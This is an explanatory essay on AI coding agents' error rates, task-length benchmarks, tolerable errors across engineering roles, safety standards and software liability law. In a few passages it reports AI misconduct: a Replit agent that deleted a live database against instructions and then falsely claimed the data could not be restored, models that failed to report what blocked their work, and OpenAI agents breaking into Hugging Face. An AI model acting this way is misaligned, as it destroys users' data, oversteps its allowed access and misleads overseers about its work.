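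The amount of code to review is also growing. Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025, and that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Finding more errors puts pressure on the people who have to fix them. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes a mid-May meeting where dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers discussed weaknesses that an Anthropic model had found in the company's code. Microsoft was struggling to fix them fast enough. A flaw that a check has caught still counts as residual error until someone fixes it.

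## Which engineering work can be given to a model that still makes errors?

A model that still makes errors can do engineering work if someone can find the errors before they do harm and undo them easily. Current models meet this condition when they suggest code, write changes for review, or work on copies that engineers can restore, but not when they work on live systems where they can destroy data. In safety-critical engineering, a model can prepare material, but a person or a qualified tool has to verify it.

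### How small error rates grow

Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, and the steps fail independently. The chance that 100 steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To raise that to 99%, the error rate per step would have to fall to about 0.01%.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has applied the same formula to tokens to argue that long answers from language models are bound to go wrong. But the formula leaves out an agent's ability to go back and correct its mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in a share e of its steps, and notices and repairs a share r of those mistakes, the uncorrected error rate is e × (1 − r) per step. The table is calculated for a mistake in 5% of steps.

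| Mistakes repaired | Uncorrected errors per step | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 80% | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 78% | 8% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 95% | 61% |

An agent can therefore be error-prone at each step and still finish long tasks, if its mistakes cause visible failures, such as a crash or a failed test, and it keeps track of what it has tried. When a long session outgrew the text a model can take in at once, older agents summarized their work and could lose the reason a fix had failed. OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes that remain available after a session outgrows that limit.

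Real failures aren't spread evenly over steps either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits what retrying can achieve. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each try, six tries would complete 98% of them. With GPT-5's pattern and a 50% chance on the mixed third, six tries would complete only 66%. Someone also has to recognize which try succeeded.

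### Task lengths at 50% success and above

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. It pays skilled people to do the tasks, runs each agent on them six times, and fits a curve of success against task length. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rather than how long it runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

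According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the 50% horizon was about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 (2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026). METR's figures above 16 hours on the same set of tasks are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure, so the newest models can probably do longer tasks.

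A 50% success rate is of little use for unattended work, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). If success fell at the same rate for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its horizon would be about 3 hours at 80% and 3 minutes at 99%.

Those two figures are rough extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Its 80% figures are uncertain too. METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

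Cutting the work into smaller pieces may help less than expected. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Half-hour pieces of a five-hour task should therefore be much easier than the whole task, but three-minute pieces should be only slightly easier than half-hour ones.

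### Real work is harder than the benchmark

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knows the project would be faster. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for tasks its own researchers delegated to agents. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

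*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. Naam's ratios for the newest models imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible as stated, which would make these figures too low. Still, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks and reaches 80% only at 12 minutes evidently fails many short tasks too, so a task's length is a poor guide to whether it is safe to delegate.

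The type of work may be a better guide to what a model can be given. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Models also struggle with work that depends on judgment. When METR tested models on designing evaluations, staff found none of the evaluations useful, although the newest models came close to the required standard (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organization Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees.

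### Five roles and the errors they can bear

The table grades engineering roles by how soon someone finds an error and how much it costs to undo. The first four rates follow from costs assumed in the text below, so a firm with different costs would get different rates. Each rate has its own denominator.

| Role | Who or what finds an error | Cost of an error | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
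| Suggesting code | The engineer, within a minute | A minute of reading | About two in three suggestions |
| Writing changes for review | Tests and a reviewer | Doing the task again | About half of changes, if review catches nearly all the bad ones |
| Working unattended on reversible systems | Automatic checks, or an engineer days later | Tracing and undoing the change | About 3% of tasks, after the checks |
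| Operating live systems | Users, after the damage | Lost data or an outage | About 1 in 100,000 actions |
| Safety-critical or licensed engineering | Possibly an accident | Injury or death | No average rate is sufficient |

### Suggesting code

If a good suggestion saves two minutes and a bad one wastes one, suggestions save time overall as long as more than a third are good. Programmers already use models this way every day, accepting or rejecting suggestions as they type or asking for advice in a chat.

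A closely directed model can save a lot of time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result and compared two models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

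Low tolerances apply even here if the engineer stops reading. A suggestion that someone accepts unread belongs in one of the stricter roles.

### Writing changes for review, and what it costs

At the leading AI companies, agents now carry out whole tasks and people judge the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people set priorities and decide what to deploy. The Rundown AI describes one success at Anthropic, in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired and tested it, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

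According to OpenAI, the median researcher's agent use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents ran for an average of 45.6 hours per researcher per day. That is roughly $53 per agent-hour, although the calculation mixes a median with an average.

Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, and an hour of the engineer's time costs $100. The agent runs for one hour. The engineer then spends 45 minutes checking the result and, if it is wrong, does the task from scratch. The expected cost is

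$53 + $75 + (failure rate × $300)

| | Agent | Review | Redoing failed tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | – | – | – | $300 |
| Agent succeeds 23% of the time | $53 | $75 | $231 | $359 |
| Agent succeeds 46% of the time | $53 | $75 | $162 | $290 |
| Agent succeeds 79% of the time | $53 | $75 | $63 | $191 |

At these costs, the agent must succeed at least 43% of the time to break even. OpenAI's agents passed that rate on such tasks between March and October.

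The table is based on a reviewer who catches every failure. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses 10% of failures, and that an engineer working alone leaves an unnoticed error in 2% of tasks. If the agent succeeds on 46% of tasks, using the agent and reviewer costs $274 per task but leaves errors in 6.4% of tasks. This is cheaper overall than an engineer working alone only if an unnoticed error costs less than about $600. If the agent succeeds on 79% of tasks, errors remain in 2.5% of tasks, and the limit rises to about $24,000.

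If the reviewer caught 99% of failures, the agent and reviewer would leave fewer errors than the engineer alone, even at 46% success, and would cost less. The comparison favors the agent, because nobody reviews the lone engineer's work. Still, a firm may gain more from better review than from a cheaper model, since halving the price of the agent would save only $26 per task.

### Working unattended on systems that can be restored

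An agent can work unattended on a separate copy of a project, where engineers can discard or reverse whatever it does. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak number of agents running at once averaged four or more, which is too many for one person to watch closely.

Without a reviewer, a 46% success rate saves an average of $138 of the engineer's time per task, or $85 after subtracting the $53 cost of the agent. If an error that gets through costs $2,500 to trace and undo, the firm can accept such errors in at most 3.4% of tasks. Since the agent fails at 54% of tasks, automatic checks would have to catch about 94% of the failures. That is realistic for a task such as making a program faster without changing its output, but not for one whose requirements nobody has written down.

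An error in a model's work can spread to other work that depends on it. OpenAI published a large set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. The mistake did little harm because OpenAI could withdraw the papers before much else relied on them. A similar mistake in a shared software library could spread to many programs before anyone noticed.

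Unattended work also depends on the agent's final report, which may be all the engineer reads. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it disclosed that models sometimes failed to report what had blocked their work. If an agent can't find a file of test data and continues without saying so, it may deliver code that looks finished. The system should therefore record missing files and failed commands itself instead of relying on the agent to report them.

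### Operating live systems

On a live system, an error can cause damage before anyone notices it. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent had been told to change nothing, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

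If each action by an agent saves $10 and a destructive one costs $1 million, the tolerable rate is one destructive action in 100,000. At 100 actions a day, that is one every 1,000 days. Tests can hardly establish a rate that low. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for its coding agent Codex, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But even if a test of 54,000 tasks produced no flags, it would show only that the true rate was probably below 1 in 18,000 tasks.

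Restricting what the agent can do is more reliable. An agent with permission only to read a database can't destroy the data, however often it errs. Engineers can also require approval for irreversible commands, keep backups that the agent can't reach, and apply each change to a small share of users first. These measures make much live work reversible or subject to review, so higher error rates are tolerable.

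### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels. For systems that operate continuously, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures:

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
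| 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can calculate how much worn-out parts contribute to these rates. They can't do the same for software, which fails whenever a particular input triggers a fault, not because it wears out. The standard therefore prescribes methods for specifying, designing, testing and reviewing software, which become stricter at each level, and requires evidence that the developers used them.

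DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, works similarly. It lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of them. Each requirement must be traceable to the code, and each part of the code to a requirement. Tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change its outcome. DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software. US guidance for large aircraft requires that a catastrophic failure have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, but this applies to the whole system.

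A model's low average error rate doesn't satisfy these standards, for several reasons.

- **It describes many programs, not the one in use.** Suppose a model writes 99.9% of functions correctly, and a flight controller contains 2,000 of them. If errors are independent, the chance that all are right is only 13.5%, and the average doesn't indicate which ones are wrong.
- **It measures the wrong thing.** A share of faulty functions can't be converted into dangerous failures per hour without knowing how often flights trigger each fault and what happens next.
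- **Testing can't confirm the required rate.** Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years.
- **It is not evidence of process.** An assessor needs to see why each requirement exists, how the code meets it and who checked it.

Both standards also cover development tools. IEC 61508 is strictest about tools whose output can end up in the running program, such as compilers, and requires evidence that they meet their specifications. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required activity and nobody verifies its output. At the highest level, qualifying a tool is about as demanding as certifying the aircraft software. A language model would be very hard to qualify, because nobody can trace its billions of parameters to requirements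 and a new version may behave differently.

In aircraft software, a tool doesn't need qualification if the developers fully verify its output. A model may therefore draft code, requirements or tests if the developers check them as thoroughly as they would a person's work. Using a model this way saves less than it does in ordinary software, because checking accounts for more of the cost of aircraft software.

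Proofs may offer a way to save more, because a manufacturer could try to qualify the proof checker instead of the model. Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries are among the best documented successes close to this kind of work, but the libraries were not certified safety systems. The manufacturer would also still have to show that the specification was right.

### Work that an engineer has to seal

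For bridges, buildings and many other public works, the law requires a licensed engineer to approve the design. In the United States, the engineer does this by sealing the documents, and may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which means their direct control and personal supervision. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) likewise forbids engineers to sign plans not prepared under their direction, or plans on subjects in which they lack competence.

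NSPE's ethics board applied these rules to AI in its Case 24-02. An engineer used AI to draft a report and produce design documents. They reviewed the report thoroughly but the designs only superficially, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board accepted the use of AI itself, but concluded that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the designs. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly holds in its AI policy that AI can't be accountable and can't replace a professional engineer's judgment.

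An engineer's duty to check a design doesn't depend on the model's error rate. An engineer who seals an elevator design can't cite a model's 99.9% accuracy as the reason for a load limit. They have to find the limit in the standard and confirm that it applies to this elevator. A model can still save time by locating the clause, drafting the calculation or listing the load cases, as a junior colleague would.

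Most software has no such gatekeeper. Programmers rarely need a license, and the organization that sets US engineering licensing exams stopped offering one in software engineering in 2019 because few people took it. The firm that ships the software decides how much checking it needs, unless a safety standard or a customer requires more.

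## Who is liable when AI-written software causes harm?

When AI-written software injures someone, the company that sold the product usually has to pay, whether a person or a model wrote the code. When the software only costs a business money, who bears the loss depends mainly on contracts, which often leave much of it with that business.

### Two failures from one coding agent

Suppose a vendor builds a coding agent on a model provider's language model, and a software firm uses the agent for two jobs.

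One job is the control software for a home battery charger, which the firm delivers to the charger's manufacturer. The charger should cut the current when the battery reaches 60 °C. The agent assumes the temperature sensor reports Fahrenheit, so it writes a cutoff of 140. The sensor reports Celsius, so the current stays on until the battery reaches 140 °C. The agent's tests are based on the same assumption, and nobody tries the software on a hot battery. A charger starts a fire that burns a homeowner and destroys a kitchen.

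The other job is accounting software for a wholesaler. Because of a faulty rule, the software pays some invoices twice, and €300,000 of the overpayment goes to suppliers that later go bankrupt.

The charger error is a hallucination if the agent stated the unit as a fact, and the accounting error is an ordinary bug. That difference matters little legally. The victims' chances depend on what they lost and which route to compensation they can use.

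| Route | Who can use it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone who has a contract with the defendant | A broken promise and a resulting loss |
| Negligence | Someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care | Carelessness and a resulting loss |
| Product liability | Someone whom a defective product harmed | A defect and a resulting loss of a kind the law covers |

### Contract

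The wholesaler can sue the software firm for delivering a program that doesn't do what the contract requires. But software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid. Under such a limit, if the wholesaler paid €80,000, it can recover at most that much and bears the other €220,000 of the loss.

The software firm may then try to recover its €80,000 from the vendor of the coding agent. Vendor agreements commonly limit liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, say €12,000. Even a claim for that amount will probably fail, because the vendor never promised correct code.

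| Party | Share of the €300,000 loss |
|---|---|
| Wholesaler | €220,000 |
| Software firm | €68,000 to €80,000 |
| Coding-tool vendor and model provider | €0 to €12,000 |

In its 2024 terms of use for individuals, OpenAI warned that "Output may not always be accurate" and made users responsible for checking it. It also limited its liability to the larger of $100 and what the user had paid over the previous 12 months. Business customers sign separate agreements, usually with their own liability limits.

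Several providers also offer business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the cost of certain claims by outsiders. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced indemnities in 2023 or early 2024 for claims that a model's output infringes someone's copyright. These help a firm whose agent reproduced protected code, but not one whose agent chose the wrong temperature unit. Some agreements also require the customer to cover claims against the provider that arise from the customer's own product.

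Courts don't enforce every limit on liability. Many countries don't let a company exclude liability for deliberate or grossly careless conduct, and German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses. A wholesaler with enough bargaining power can also negotiate a higher limit before it signs.

The homeowner has no contract with the software firm, the vendor or the model provider, so their only possible contract claim is against the shop that sold the charger.

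### Negligence

A negligence claim depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly, but many weigh the same factors.

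Suppose testing the charger with a heated battery costs €2,000, there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a dangerous mistake that the test would expose, and the resulting fires would cost €5 million. The test prevents an expected loss of €50,000, or 25 times its cost, so skipping it is careless.

Suppose the firm does run the test, and the chance of a remaining dangerous fault falls to 1 in 10,000, which reduces the expected loss to €500. By this formula, the firm would not have to pay €100,000 for a formal proof, even if the proof removed the risk completely. If a fire happens anyway, the firm has not been negligent, and the homeowner can't recover damages from it by suing for negligence.

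Published error rates affect P. Studies such as Churilov's show that models still invent packages, and looking up a package name takes almost no effort. A firm that installs unchecked packages would therefore struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Relying on tests that a model wrote after seeing its own code would also be risky, because such tests caught few faults in the experiments described earlier.

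The homeowner could bring a negligence claim against several companies:

- **The charger's manufacturer** sold a device that can start fires without testing its temperature cutoff.
- **The software firm** accepted an assumption that it could have checked in the sensor's documentation.
- **The coding-tool vendor** is a harder target, because it didn't know about the charger. The claim would be stronger if the agent had falsely reported testing the software on the real device, and the vendor knew that its agent made such reports.
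- **The model provider** is further removed still. It could argue that it supplied a general tool to professionals and warned them to check the output.

US courts have generally not recognized computer malpractice as a separate claim, so most programmers must meet ordinary standards of care rather than the stricter professional duties of, for example, a licensed engineer.

Negligence is less useful to the wholesaler because, in many legal systems, people usually can't recover a purely financial loss in negligence, although there are exceptions for some false statements. A Canadian tribunal applied such an exception in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, found that the airline had not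 taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's 2024 *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) imposes strict liability, which means the homeowner doesn't have to prove carelessness. It covers software in any form, including programs on a device, cloud services and AI systems. Lawyers disputed whether software on its own was a product under the previous directive, which dated from 1985.

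The new rules apply to products that companies first sell or put into use on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

Anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that develops a product for its own use, such as a factory that has an agent write software for its furnace. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then sells it is liable as a manufacturer too.

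The homeowner can claim the full amount from either the charger's manufacturer or the software firm, which made a defective component. If the responsible company is outside the EU, its EU importer or authorized representative is also liable. A manufacturer that pays can usually try to recover the money from the software firm. But if the firm was a small enterprise when it sold its software, the two companies can agree in advance to rule this out. Neither that agreement nor any other contract term or financial cap affects the homeowner's rights.

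It is less clear whether the homeowner could also claim against the coding-tool vendor or the model provider. The agent is software, and the directive's preamble names providers of AI systems as manufacturers, so the homeowner could argue that a defective agent caused the fire. The vendor would reply that its agent was not part of the charger and supplied only source code, which the preamble classes as information rather than a product. The charger's finished software is clearly a product, but courts will have to decide whether liability for it extends to the vendor or the model provider.

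### Which losses the directive covers

Only people can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table applies the rules to the two failures.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The homeowner's burns | Yes |
| Medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| The kitchen | Yes |
| A laptop used for work and at home | Yes |
| Tools used only for the homeowner's business | No |
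| The charger itself | No |
| Family photos lost with the laptop | Yes, unless the homeowner can restore them at no cost |
| Work files lost with the laptop | No |
| The wholesaler's €300,000 | No |

The rules for data are narrower than those for other property. A laptop that the homeowner uses partly for work is covered, but a file used partly for work isn't. National law determines whether the homeowner can also recover compensation for pain and suffering. The new rules no longer exclude the first €500 of property damage (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

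The wholesaler's claim fails because the wholesaler is a company and its loss is purely financial. Most business losses from faulty software are also purely financial, so the directive changes less for many firms than its broad definition of "product" suggests.

### Proving the defect

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses, including misuse. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a line in the manual saying "AI-written software may contain errors" wouldn't protect the charger's manufacturer.

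The homeowner still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. This would be difficult after a kitchen fire and without access to the source code, so the directive helps in two ways.

One is disclosure. If the homeowner shows the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. For AI-written software, this could include the prompts, the agent's logs, the test results and the record of who reviewed the code. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

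The other is a set of presumptions. The court must assume that the product is defective if any of these applies:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage. This can include a rule that the product must keep logs.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

A charger bursting into flames while charging a battery is an obvious malfunction, so the homeowner may never need to find the wrong number in the code. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

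In a less obvious case, an AI-written insulin-pump controller might occasionally deliver slightly too much insulin to a patient whose other illnesses could explain the symptoms. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with records showing that the pump delivered the right dose.

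These rules make good records valuable to a careful firm. In a lawsuit, an agent's report that "all tests passed" would do little to help the firm if the agent's logs showed otherwise.

### Updates, open source and undiscoverable defects

A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the product left its control. But makers of connected products can keep changing the software for years, so the directive limits this defense. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for harm caused by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If an agent writes a faulty update for the charger in 2028, the manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the original software was sound.

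The directive doesn't itself require anyone to provide updates, and a manufacturer that supplied an update isn't liable for its absence if the owner never installed it. Liability normally ends ten years after the product's first sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, even if the manufacturer makes it through a software update.

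The directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes an AI-written temperature library on GitHub isn't liable under it. But a company that builds the library into a charger is liable for the library's defects as if they were its own. Developers lose the exemption if they charge for the software, or if they collect personal data in exchange for it and use that data for anything other than improving the software.

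Suppose the agent invents a package name, an attacker registers a malicious package under that name (slopsquatting), and the package disables the charger's temperature cutoff. If the charger was defective, the attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the homeowner. But the court may reduce homeowners' compensation if they were partly at fault for the damage, for example because they carelessly ignored a security update.

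The manufacturer also has a defense if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available at the time. What its own engineers knew is irrelevant. The defense doesn't cover the wrong temperature unit, since heating one battery would have exposed the error. Member states can remove this defense for certain types of product.

### National laws and the missing directive

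An EU directive works through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by September, and twelve other states had drafts. That month, Baird (2026) listed France and Ireland among seven states that hadn't published draft legislation. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

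A homeowner in a country that misses the deadline can't simply rely on the directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If they can't, the homeowner may have a claim against the state. Countries that act on time also differ in some respects, including compensation for non-material damage (LexBlog, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025).

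In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. It could also have helped with losses that the product rules do not cover, where national law allows compensation for them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

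The European Parliament debated the gap on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal back. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the center-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full set of rules.

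The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, named Axel Voss, a center-right member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

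Van Sparrentak's point about testing is strong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such a victim would get nothing under product liability if the agent wasn't yet on the market, and a company can't claim under the directive anyway.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German courts have begun to decide whether a company is responsible for false statements its AI system produces. Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam" produced overviews that began with "Yes", described subscription traps, and linked the publisher to unrelated companies. The first source they listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

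On 28 May, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), prohibited Google from repeating most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Search engines usually have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation of the law. The court denied Google this protection because the overviews were its own content. They rearranged and reworded the material and included claims that none of the linked pages made.

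Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement doesn't normally free its author from liability. The overview read as a complete answer and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. Google also pointed out that the overviews had since changed, but the court found that its algorithms might produce the same claims again.

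Other courts may not follow this reasoning. Four days later, a Berlin court treated AI summaries as a way of presenting other people's information and rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims against a search engine. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) finds the Berlin view closer to the traditional distinction in European law between authors and intermediaries. In June, So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal the Munich decision. Vetrugno (2026) writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that Germany's highest civil court may address the issue first in a case from Hamm.

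The ruling applies only partly to code. The point that applies most readily is that a company can't disown its system's output on the grounds that no employee wrote it. The software firm could hardly make that argument, since it sold the charger software as its own work. The point matters more for the coding-tool vendor, which might otherwise claim that it only passes the model's output to the programmer.

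The court also stressed that Google could have checked its overviews against the pages they were based on. Similarly, a vendor can have its agent check package names against a registry, or function calls against the installed library. If the vendor omits an easy check like this, a court may be less willing to accept that the user was responsible for the error.

But the court ordered Google to stop making certain statements, which German law allows without a finding of fault. The homeowner needs compensation, which requires fault under the general German rule on negligence. The case also concerned a company's right to its reputation, which a wrong temperature limit doesn't affect.

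The people harmed are also in different positions. The publisher had never agreed to Google's terms and could not check the overview before others read it. The homeowner is in much the same position with the charger. A software firm, however, is a professional user that accepted terms that included an instruction to check the output, so Google's argument that users can verify the answer would be much stronger against the firm.

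The court also noted that the only right the AI Act itself gives an affected person is to complain to a regulator, though the person keeps any rights under other laws. The Act doesn't compensate people harmed by AI companies, though Kokalari may be right that it contains enough rules for those companies.

### The United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree on whether software is a product. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 summary of the law defines a product as tangible property, and includes other things only if they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible property. The charger is clearly a product, so its manufacturer can be strictly liable for the fire even if the fault is in the software. The uncertainty mainly affects claims against the software firm, the vendor and the model provider.

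In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but distinguished them from claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the case.

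This distinction would probably help the homeowner, because faulty control software harms people by making a device do something dangerous, not by expressing an idea. Since every copy of the charger software contains the same wrong limit, a court would probably treat the error as a design defect. In many states, the homeowner would then have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This is easy for the charger, because the alternative is the correct temperature limit. For a language model, the claimant would need to show how the developer could have trained or restricted it differently.

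The wholesaler would face much the same obstacle in the United States as in Europe. Under the economic loss rule, courts there generally leave purely financial losses from a faulty product to contract law. They often apply the law on the sale of goods to packaged software. That law can imply a promise of ordinary quality, but sellers can usually exclude such promises in writing.

Two bills in Congress would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about the models. The RISE Act would probably have little effect on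 most software work, since few programmers belong to a licensed profession. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

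### Does "inevitable" mean "excusable"?

A company could defend itself by citing the proofs that hallucination is inevitable. If no developer can build a model that is always right, it seems unfair to blame a developer for an error nobody could have ruled out.

American law offers some support for this argument. According to a well-known comment in the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of the law, the seller of an "unavoidably unsafe" product isn't strictly liable for the harm it does if the seller prepares it properly and warns of the danger. One example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have severe side effects but protected against a disease that is almost always fatal. A model provider could argue that its product is also useful, impossible to perfect and sold with a warning.

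A Georgia court accepted a related argument in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. It also rejected the idea that OpenAI was negligent merely because it operated a system capable of mistakes, since this would amount to strict liability. The Munich judges, by contrast, did not count users' supposed knowledge of AI in Google's favor.

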